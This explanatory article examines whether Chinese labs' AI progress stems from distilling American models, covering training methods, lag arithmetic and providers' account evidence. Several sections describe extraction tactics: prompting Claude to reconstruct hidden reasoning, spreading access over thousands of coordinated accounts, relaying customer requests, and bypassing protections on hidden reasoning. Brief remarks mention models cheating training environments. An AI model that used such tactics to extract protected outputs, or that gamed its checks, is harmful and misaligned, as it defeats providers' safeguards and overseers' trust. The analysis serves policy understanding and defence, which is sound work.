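# Attributing a follower lab's AI progress to distillation or to its own innovation

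## Distillation and the dispute over it

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have used it for over a decade, mostly to turn their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. It became a trade policy issue once American companies began accusing foreign rivals of distilling their models.

Frontier labs are the few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable language models at any given time. Follower labs reach similar capability later. The best known are the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. When a follower releases a model nearly as good as the frontier labs' models, part of its capability may come from training on their outputs and part from the follower's own research, data and computing power. Observers disagree about how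 large each part is, and most of those who speak confidently about it have a financial or policy interest in the answer.

### The stages of training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. Developers train the model in stages, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the probabilities become useful.

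In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict each next token in enormous collections of text, including much of the public internet. It picks up facts, grammar and a fair amount of reasoning. Many labs then add mid-training, in which the model keeps predicting tokens but on a smaller, richer selection of mathematics, code, long documents and worked solutions. The boundary between the two stages is loose, and *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a policy paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides training into only pretraining and post-training.

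Post-training turns a predictor of text into a system that follows instructions and solves problems. One part, supervised fine-tuning, is imitation. The developer collects prompts with good responses, and the model learns to reproduce the responses token by token. In the other part, reinforcement learning, the developer supplies problems and a way of checking answers, such as a software test, a known numerical result or another model acting as judge. The model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of the steps that led to success. According to an October 2026 analysis in the Hindustan Times, American firms now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024.

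A model can learn by imitating examples from any source, including a competitor's model, but reinforcement learning needs the model's own attempts because it corrects what that model tends to do. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that generating these attempts takes most of the computation in reinforcement learning, and that another model's text cannot replace them. A follower lab with an excellent model to distill from therefore still needs chips and the software to run reinforcement learning at scale.

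CNAS points out that a model that has already imitated good solutions can solve more of the problems it meets in reinforcement learning. It earns rewards on harder problems and develops better strategies from them, whereas a model that fails every attempt at a problem has no success to learn from. Distilled examples could therefore save a lab some of the work of improving its model, but the lab would still need reinforcement learning.

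### Strict and loose distillation

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who worked at Google on systems that classify images and speech. These systems are ordinarily trained using only the correct label for each example. A large, well-trained classifier outputs a probability for every possible label. Given a picture of a BMW, it may assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times greater than the one for "carrot". These ratios among wrong answers carry a good deal of information about how the classifier generalises. Hinton and colleagues trained a small model to match the whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets.

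The difficulty is that a confident teacher pushes the wrong answers so close to zero that they barely affect training. The remedy is a setting called temperature. The network computes a score *z* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities *q*:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature *T* is normally 1. Suppose the scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 1 for carrot. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%. At *T* = 5 they become 68%, 21% and 11%, and the ordering of the wrong answers is clear. The student learns to match these softened probabilities at the same high temperature, then runs at *T* = 1 in use. Training minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, where *p* is the teacher's distribution and *q* the student's. Where the correct labels are known, a second term with a lower weight rewards the right answer.

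On a standard test of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors, and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was trained to match the probabilities the large network gave to each digit, known as soft targets. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It still learned about 3s from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits, and it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after the researchers corrected a single setting that governs how readily it answers "3".

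In a language model the classes are tokens, so the teacher produces a probability distribution over its entire vocabulary at every position in a text. A developer that holds the teacher's weights can read these probabilities, but customers usually cannot. They reach the model through an app or an API, an interface through which their software sends prompts and receives replies, and they usually get back only the one token sampled at each position. Some APIs have disclosed the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens, but these are a small part of the vocabulary, and a student that splits text into different tokens cannot match them directly. As Lambert notes in Interconnects, an API rules out the strict method in practice.

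The distillation in today's headlines is the looser kind, in which the student learns to predict text that the teacher wrote. Lambert thinks "synthetic data" describes it better. The strict method minimizes the cross-entropy against the teacher's full distribution, which equals the average of −log *q* over tokens drawn from that distribution, so training on sampled text pushes the student the same way on average. But each draw gives the student only one token, while the strict method gives it the probability of every token. Hinton and colleagues found these soft targets attractive because they carry more information per example, with less noise, and often require far less data. A distiller who has only text must make up some of the difference with more of it, so providers count suspected distillation in millions of exchanges, each consisting of a prompt and its response.

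### What a student can take from a teacher

The simplest thing a lab can take from a teacher model is its answers. The lab writes or generates a large set of prompts, sends them to the teacher, discards poor replies and trains its own model to imitate the rest. It can also add such text to its pretraining or mid-training data, where good new material is scarce.

Before replying, current models write a long reasoning trace in which they try approaches and catch mistakes. Training on these traces exposes a student model to the method as well as the result, which is why frontier labs usually hide them. Distillers look for ways around this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts, which the company attributes to DeepSeek, that asked its model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The resulting text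 is a reconstruction that may differ from the hidden trace, but it could still be used for training.

Logs of tool-use sessions have become valuable more recently. A model working as an agent searches, edits files, runs programs, reads error messages and tries again, and the session log records each decision in context. Anthropic says the accounts it linked to Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on tool use and coding. Lambert, in Interconnects, agreed that Claude was an unusually good teacher model for this behaviour in February 2026, but expected the advantage to shrink within months as other models caught up.

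A teacher model can also grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning on a task with no simple answer key, the student attempts the task and the teacher's grade serves as the reward. Some grading takes a highly capable model. CNAS gives the example of judging whether a whole codebase has been moved to another programming language with every feature intact, whereas any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek sent Claude grading requests of this kind, and that distillers also had Claude generate the tasks. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek ran live training on those grades, because it had spread its access over so many accounts. He thinks small experiments are more likely.

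A lab may also use the teacher to clean its existing data, removing duplicates, junk and solutions with subtle errors. Lambert regards most distillation as benign processing of this sort. Cleaning improves the student's training data, even though the student may never train on a sentence the teacher wrote.

None of these uses guarantees a gain. According to Interconnects, researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. Fitting another model's text into a training pipeline is a research problem, and Lambert suspects that Chinese labs have become very good at it. Skill in distilling is therefore a kind of innovation, which makes it harder to separate distillation cleanly from innovation.

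### A common practice and its contested form

Frontier labs routinely distil their own models, as Anthropic acknowledges in the same post where it accuses its rivals. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers make specialised versions of its models, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to build Olmo 3, its openly published model. Some companies also distil other companies' models. Elon Musk has said that his company distilled OpenAI's models while developing Grok and that this is widespread in the industry, according to Dir.bg's *Разследване*, a Bulgarian report that relays TechCrunch. China's commerce ministry says some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models, but Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) does not name them.

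The limits on distillation are mainly contractual. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* summarises OpenAI's services agreement as generally forbidding customers to use its outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China.

Accusers call forbidden distillation "adversarial distillation", but they define the term differently. CNAS defines it as the extraction of model capabilities at scale, through unauthorised access to American AI systems or the infrastructure behind them, to develop models for a foreign adversary or for entities under an adversary's jurisdiction or direction. Unauthorised access includes getting round technical, contractual, identity or geographic controls and using fraudulent credentials. This definition would not cover an American start-up that did the same thing for its own product.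 OpenAI's definition, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, has no foreign-adversary condition and covers any systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another. CNAS also assumes that capabilities are transferred, although a provider's own servers record only requests and replies.

American firms and officials say that the followers depend on distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was free-riding on American labs, according to the Taipei Times (2026), and Anthropic wrote that the advances of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model for its own Kimi K3, and in September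 three American security agencies issued an advisory against four Chinese labs, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). OpenAI then accused Moonshot of distillation too, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, says that K3's gains come from original architecture and that it is not a distilled copy of existing models, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. China's commerce ministry calls the accusations groundless and says distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites AI experts who called the July charge "political" and "reckless". Lambert does not consider distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese labs achieve in post-training.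 Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, attacked K3 on other grounds but conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

Some of these statements are compatible. A lab that calls distillation normal has not denied doing it, and a model with an original architecture can still have trained on Claude's answers. Most of the speakers also have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the Chinese models, Moonshot's reputation depends on originality, and Lambert builds open models with the help of synthetic data from other developers' systems.

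### Why the amount matters

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to limit the computing power available to Chinese labs. Anthropic, which supports the controls, says it is a mistake to read strong Chinese models as evidence that the policy has failed, because their progress relies on the outputs of American models and distilling at scale itself requires advanced chips. If distillation contributes a lot to Chinese progress, the controls constrain the labs more than their releases suggest, and the labs are gaining capabilities through American APIs. If it contributes little, the labs have found better methods or more chips than expected, and closing the accounts used for distillation will not change much. Lambert accepts part of Anthropic's premise. In Interconnects, he describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute that is far easier to arrange than smuggling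 tens of thousands of processors. But he thinks restricting chip sales would achieve far more than trying to police distillation.

How much providers should spend on protection depends on how much follower labs gain from distillation. Anthropic's new defences might cost it 5–7% of its revenue, according to the analysis in the Hindustan Times, and the company now charges for suspect requests even when Claude refuses them. CNAS wants the government to go further and prepare sanctions against Chinese developers that persist. It concedes that nobody can yet measure the gain precisely, but thinks the existing evidence is enough to act on. That evidence may justify cheap measures such as sharing warnings between companies, but heavy sanctions, or limits that inconvenience every paying customer, require a better estimate of what they would prevent.

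Forecasts of the American lead also depend on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Some experts liken China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, quick but unable to pass the boat. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September that China can "never get ahead" while it distils. The Hindustan Times reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, told staff in July that the firm would not distil, because the method could keep closing the gap but would hardly let a company surpass the leaders. If China depends heavily on distillation, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the United States would lose less of its lead by being cautious. If Chinese progress is mostly homegrown, the same slowdown could end the American lead.

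A student model can sometimes overtake its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of its larger Opus, and Lambert, writing in Interconnects, attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company. He thinks a Chinese student model is unlikely to overtake its American teachers in the same way, but he does not rule it out.

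## What it means to credit progress to distillation

Crediting a follower lab's progress to distillation involves three separate claims: that the lab collected a frontier model's outputs, that it trained its own model on them, and that this training improved the model by some amount. Most of the public evidence concerns the first claim.

### Use, incorporation and effect

A lab can train on another model's outputs and gain little from it, as DeepSeek's use of Claude may illustrate. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, out of about 16 million across three Chinese labs. Toner (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, described the 16 million as interactions that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts", since a provider has to infer a customer's purpose from the requests. Even if Anthropic judged correctly, Lambert, writing in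 Interconnects, expected the exchanges to have a negligible effect on V4, the model DeepSeek was then preparing. He thought 150,000 samples were barely enough for a serious experiment and were probably the work of a small team unknown to most of the company's training staff.

Lambert's judgement is an estimate. For Moonshot and MiniMax, which accounted for nearly all the other exchanges, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That gives 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. At the same rate, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 to 3.75 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, DeepSeek's own reasoning model, into smaller models. The number of exchanges therefore can't rule out an effect on a narrow skill. But DeepSeek asked Claude only for grades in some exchanges,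 and these were probably much shorter, so Lambert's conclusion seems more likely than not.

Incorporation is harder to establish from outside. A lab may throw away what it collected, or use it to train an experimental model that it never releases. A lab may also train on frontier outputs without opening an account. CNAS (2026) warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's capabilities, others can distil from that developer's model. Frontier outputs can also enter training data through text found online. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, mentions a recent Microsoft model that was supposed to develop its reasoning from scratch. He doubts that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace from the training text, because such traces are now all over the internet.

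### The counterfactual lag

The effect of distillation is the difference between the model a lab built and the model it would have had on the same date without frontier outputs. Nobody can observe the second model, so any estimate of the effect relies on a guess about it.

Most estimates express the difference in months of lag, which has two meanings. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the frontier reached the follower's present performance) from a forward-looking gap (how long the follower will take to reach the frontier's present performance). For Kimi K3, the estimates were about five months backward and more than eight months forward. Lag usually means the backward-looking gap, which is safer to use because the forward-looking gap depends on a forecast of the follower's progress.

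The lag that the follower would have had without frontier outputs is its counterfactual lag. Two formulas follow:

$$\text{erased lead} = \text{counterfactual lag} - \text{observed lag}$$

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{erased lead}}{\text{counterfactual lag}}$$

A December 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cites Epoch AI's figure of about 7 months for the average observed lag. It also cites the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which would expect a lag of about 13 months from the American advantage in computing power alone. The erased lead is then 13 − 7 = 6 months, and the share of the expected lead that was erased is 6/13, or 46%.

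The 46% is a share of the lead that the frontier labs would otherwise have had, not the share of the follower's capability that came from distillation. If both sides started from the same point 36 months ago, a follower now 7 months behind has covered 29 months' worth of the frontier's path. Without distillation it would have covered 23, so distillation accounts for 6 of the 29 months, or 21% of the follower's progress since the start.

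The result is also sensitive to the counterfactual lag, the less certain input. A value of 10 months would give an erased lead of 3 months and a share of 30%, while 16 months would give 9 months and 56%. ChinaTalk adds two months to the observed lag because American labs often hold finished models back before release. If the same delay belongs in the counterfactual lag, the erased lead stays at 6 months and the share drops to 40%. If it belongs only in the observed lag, the erased lead shrinks to 4 months.

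A single lag figure also averages over very different tasks. According to scaling01, K3 was about as good at coding as the leading American models in July 2026, but it trailed a seven-month-old American model on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster of Stanford defines a lead as the set of tasks a user can do with one country's models and not with the other's. By that definition, China leads on work that needs a strong model running on the user's own machines without the developer's permission. A lab that distilled mainly for coding could have closed most of the gap in coding and almost none of it in mathematics.

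It also matters whether the claim is about a lab or a country. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, published in Interconnected (not Interconnects), whose author visited most of China's leading labs, objects that people have stretched accusations against three of them to cover the entire country. The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose lab A trails by 7 months and would have trailed by 13 without distillation, while lab B never distilled and trails by 9. Without distillation, China's best model would trail by 9 months instead of 7, so distillation narrowed the country's gap by 2 months and lab A's by 6. If lab B had trained on lab A's outputs, however, it would also be further behind without distillation, and the country's figure would be higher than 2 months.

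### Substitutes for a frontier model

A lab that couldn't train on frontier models' outputs would look for the next best source of data, and the counterfactual lag depends on how good that source is. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, thinks it would be quite good. He points out that American labs buy similar data from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which earn billions of dollars by hiring experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. He describes this as distilling from humans, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same work. Labs prefer to distil from models, as Zyphra does, because it is vastly cheaper and preserves much of the quality.

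More reinforcement learning could also replace some of the teacher's examples. A lab can get the first successes that reinforcement learning builds on by having its own model attempt each problem many times, training it on the attempts that succeed, and repeating. This takes more computation. DeepSeek showed early on that a lab could do without the teacher's examples altogether, by training a reasoning model using only reinforcement learning on a pretrained base. Beren says the result was less efficient and "slightly wonky", but it worked. He thinks the real bottlenecks are other things, such as building varied training environments (sets of tasks with automatic checks) that a model can't cheat.

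Beren's argument is strong evidence that a lab can manage without frontier outputs, but much weaker evidence about how long that would take, and he gives no figure. A former ByteDance researcher quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that some labs short of chips and good data distilled from Claude "just to be fast" rather than build their own infrastructure. If distillation mainly saves time, it may still have put a lab several months ahead of where it would otherwise be, even if the lab could eventually have reached the same capability without it.

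Substitution also means that losing access to Claude alone is different from losing access to all frontier models, though the public debate tends to merge the two. A lab cut off only from Claude might lose almost nothing, because it can turn to OpenAI's or Google's models, or to an open Chinese model that has already learned from Claude. A lab without any frontier outputs would lose more, because it has to fall back on paid experts and its own reinforcement learning. Anthropic and Beren could therefore both be right when Anthropic says that a lab trained heavily on Claude and Beren says that cutting the lab off from Claude would barely slow it.

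It also matters when access ends. A lab that never had frontier outputs would have spent years recruiting experts and building training environments, whereas a lab cut off this month has to start from whatever it has. The counterfactual lag describes the lab that had time to adapt, so a sudden cut could at first set a follower back further than the erased lead implies. Either lab would also have to spend resources on substitutes for distillation. CNAS notes that distillers generate their data on American infrastructure, which leaves their own scarce chips free for other work. A lab that had to produce the data itself would have fewer chips for research, and that loss is part of distillation's effect.

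### Why contributions do not add up

Even with perfect measurements, there may be no single answer to how much of a lab's progress came from distillation and how much from its own work. In a hypothetical example, a lab trains the same base model in different ways and gives each version the same test.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 40 |
| Base model with the lab's own post-training | 50 |
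| Base model with distillation | 48 |
| Base model with both | 54 |

The lab's own post-training alone raises the base model's score from 40 to 50, and distillation alone raises it to 48, but together they raise it to 54, a gain of 14 points rather than 18. Their effects overlap, perhaps because both teach the model to check its steps in mathematics, which it needs to learn only once. Distillation is therefore worth 8 points if counted first (48 − 40) and 4 if counted last (54 − 50). Using the same four scores, an accuser could say that distillation supplied 57% of the gain, and the accused lab could say 29%.

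The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who produced it, averages over the possible orders. For each order in which the ingredients could have been added, one records how much the score rose when distillation joined, then takes the mean. Two ingredients have only two orders:

$$\frac{(48-40)+(54-50)}{2}=6$$

The same calculation gives the lab's own post-training (10 + 6)/2 = 8 points. The method's main attraction is that the two values sum to 14, exactly the gain to be divided. Three ingredients can be added in six orders, and the lab would need eight trained models, one for each combination.

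The ingredients can also reinforce each other. If distilled examples give reinforcement learning its first successes on hard problems, the model with both might score 62. Distillation would then add 8 points if counted first and 12 if counted last, and its Shapley value would be 10. Training experiments are needed to determine whether distillation and a lab's own work overlap or reinforce each other, and the answer probably varies by skill.

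The Shapley value splits credit fairly, but it does not predict what would happen if the frontier model's outputs were no longer available. For that, the relevant figure is distillation's contribution when it is counted last, after the lab's own post-training. In the original example, the lab keeps its own post-training, loses distillation and falls from 54 to 50. If the frontier's score on this test had been rising by one point a month, those 4 points would mean that distillation had erased four months of the frontier's lead. If the lab instead put the money and staff time it had spent on distilling into more post-training of its own, it might reach 52, which would reduce the effect to 2 points.

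### Other gains from following

A follower lab benefits from coming second even if it never trains on another lab's outputs. ChinaTalk calls all the benefits of coming second "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to escape the wind, and treats distillation as one channel among several. A follower can also adopt efficiency methods that frontier labs have already proven, or read about promising techniques in their blog posts. Drafting also includes spying and gossip. A follower can buy the training environments and specialised datasets that frontier labs used, often for far less a few months later. In ChinaTalk's hypothetical example, one of two identical labs waits and pays a tenth of the price for the same data, so it gets the same training result and has money left over.

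Knowing that something can be done is valuable in itself. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structure, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Other labs likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. AI Under Heaven reports a source's view that without the launch of ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. A counterfactual that removed all American influence might therefore leave DeepSeek with no language model. The counterfactual for distillation removes only the outputs used in training and keeps ChatGPT's example.

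Frontier labs also learn from followers, which affects how much a follower's innovations can be credited with closing the gap. Epoch AI notes that if both sides gain equally from a technique, a tenfold gap in computing power remains tenfold. When DeepSeek publishes a more efficient design and American labs adopt it, DeepSeek's model improves but its lag may not shrink. A follower's own research can therefore explain much of its capability but little of its catching up. Epoch AI doubts that labs with less computing power invent faster than those with more, and suspects that copied ideas help both sides too evenly to make up for a tenfold gap. It considered training on frontier outputs the most compelling explanation, perhaps reducing the computation needed several-fold, though it describes the evidence as patchy.

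Progress that comes from hiring is difficult to classify. Researchers who move from a frontier lab to a follower know which methods failed as well as which worked, and this may save the follower months of experiments. This transfer of knowledge isn't distillation, but outsiders may struggle to tell whether a new method came from the frontier lab or was the follower's own.

ChinaTalk treats chips as a separate channel. In 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, Luisa Rodriguez says that American chips, bought, smuggled or rented abroad, will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, planning to train a model on some 300 rented servers and fly home with it. Such a model would depend on American hardware even if its training data contained nothing written by Claude. In a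 post on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic names talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation as the reasons Chinese models are close, but does not say how much each contributes.

These channels can also change at the same time. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, describes both tighter American rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation. Reuters linked delays at the Chinese lab Zhipu to reduced access to chips, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was struggling with the new defences. If Chinese models fall further behind, the wider gap alone won't show which restriction caused it.

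The 6 months in the earlier calculation can be misread in the same way. That figure is the lag predicted by computing power minus the observed lag, so it covers everything that lets the follower do better than its chips suggest, including distillation, cheaper datasets and copied methods. ChinaTalk guesses that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than the 6.5 months that IFP credits to distillation.

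### A teacher that only grades

A lab might have its model write eight answers to each of a million questions, have a frontier model score each answer out of ten, and use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The lab's model never sees any text the frontier model wrote. According to scaling01, using a stronger model as a judge can count as distillation, but Beren uses the word only for training on another model's text and treats reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts as separate.

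The lab has plainly used the frontier model. It has also incorporated the model's outputs, since its marks determined how the student's weights changed, so this is distillation in the sense of training one model on another's outputs. It is a limited form, however, because a mark carries far less information than a worked solution, and the training reinforced only answers the student had produced itself. A search for the frontier model's phrasing in the student's outputs might well find nothing.

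How much a frontier model contributes as a judge depends on what else could have graded the student model's answers. If an automatic check would work as well, the frontier model adds almost nothing. Otherwise, a weaker judge might reward confident mistakes, and the student would learn to make them. The lab could measure the effect by repeating the training with the best alternative judge it has and comparing the two students.

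Suppose a lab trains ten versions of its model without using any outputs from a frontier model, then asks the frontier model to grade their answers and releases the version with the highest grades. The lab has used the frontier model's outputs but has not trained on them, so it has not distilled. The grades may still have led it to release a better model than it would have chosen alone.

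## What the providers' account records show

Anthropic and OpenAI can see who opened an account, how the customer paid, where the requests came from and, usually, what the customer asked and what the model replied. Their accusations against Chinese labs rest on these records. Outsiders have only the summaries that the companies choose to publish. Those summaries contained no numbers in January 2025, but by September 2026 Anthropic was attributing more than 150 million exchanges to a single lab.

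### The first accusations

After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models, Liu reports in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had already been banning accounts they suspected of distillation. But the statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* referred only to companies based in China "and others". It did not name DeepSeek or give the number of accounts banned.

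OpenAI went further in its February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling its models over the previous year. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, OpenAI also told Congress that it looks for customers who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Neither Semafor nor Liu reports a count of exchanges from OpenAI.

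Anthropic published the first counts on 23 February. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through about 24,000 accounts in all. It did not say whether the labs had used its API, its chat app or its coding tool, as Lambert pointed out in Interconnects. Google also reported in February that others were trying to copy its models, but named no lab, according to an Economist article in Mint.

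### Larger counts from Anthropic

In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* puts the number of accounts at more than 25,000. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, puts it at almost 25,000.

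In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages below are each count divided by the number of days it covers.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
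| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover periods of such different lengths that they are a poor way to rank the labs. DeepSeek's count is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic does not say whether DeepSeek used Claude less in the rest of the summer or whether the count leaves out those weeks.

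The two counts of Alibaba's exchanges with Claude cover periods that overlap by 36 days, so they cannot be added together. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges from the June accusation fell within the overlap, the other count would still include at least 122 million over its remaining 56 days. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the June accusation. Alibaba may have more than tripled its use of Claude, or Anthropic may have later identified traffic it had missed. These counts can rise because of better detection as well as more distillation.

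Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, so people who thought they were using a Chinese model received Claude's answers. It reports that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi, according to Anthropic, ran its customers' past sessions through Claude to produce training data but did not send those customers Claude's answers.

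Anthropic gave no counts for the remaining two labs, SenseTime and MiniMax. It says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. It accuses MiniMax of secretly owning a service that resells access to Claude and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that the service's purpose was to harvest the conversations, because it offered no Chinese models, even MiniMax's own. That inference is weaker than the others, because reselling Claude in a country where Anthropic does not offer it could be profitable even without harvesting the conversations.

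The September disclosure offers little support for the White House's claim that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3. Anthropic mentions Fable as a target only in its account of Zhipu, which tried to extract the model's cybersecurity skills and gave up. It says the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus, another Claude model. Moonshot may have distilled Fable as well, but the disclosure contains no evidence of it.

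### OpenAI's July campaign

OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. In July its president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. On 30 September the company published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which described attempts to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. OpenAI said the operators had not broken its encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations.

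The activity began at a low level on 1 July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that about 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests fitting the extraction pattern on 24 and 25 July, and that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but was unsure whether all the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons".

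OpenAI also did not disclose how many attempts succeeded, which models the operators targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The disclosure is therefore evidence of an attempt, and outsiders cannot tell whether Moonshot obtained useful reasoning traces. Any traces it obtained in late July would have come too late to contribute much to K3, which was already drawing accusations that month.

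In November OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out its defences more fully. OpenAI now attributed some attempts to DeepSeek as well as to people linked to Moonshot, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* adds that the pace of suspected distillation had risen sharply over the summer. Each account may have sent a handful of requests or many thousands, so these counts don't show how much text anyone collected.

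### The labs' replies

DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's memo when Liu wrote about it in February, and none of the three labs that Anthropic named that month had responded publicly by the time of the Economist article in Mint. SCSP records a denial from Alibaba, but of a separate allegation about supplying chips. Anthropic's September disclosure includes no response from any of the seven labs. Silence is weak evidence either way, since a company facing possible sanctions has good legal reasons to say nothing.

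Moonshot denied in July that it had distilled K3, according to Tom's Hardware. The denial came before Anthropic described the relayed customer requests and OpenAI described the July campaign, so it does not answer either charge. Some Chinese researchers have instead called American labs hypocritical for training their own models on other people's intellectual property. Engadget made the same complaint about OpenAI, which authors and others have accused of using their copyrighted work without consent. The complaint is about whether distillation is wrong and has no bearing on whether the labs did it.

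### From accounts to a named lab

A single request for a careful data analysis looks like ordinary work, but Anthropic takes tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts as a sign that someone is collecting training data. It then looks for accounts that act together. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek, for instance, shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Such similarities suggest a common operator without revealing who it is.

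To identify the operator, Anthropic compared network addresses and examined request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. It says it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans, and saw nearly half of the traffic move to a new Claude model within a day of the model's launch. Other companies had sometimes seen the same operators on their own systems.

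Metadata that identifies an employee is a much stronger clue than a switch to a new model on its release day, because the metadata points to one lab, while any well-informed customer might make the switch. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all its February attributions, but it has not published the metadata, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that evidence is. Publishing it would also show the operators what to hide next time.

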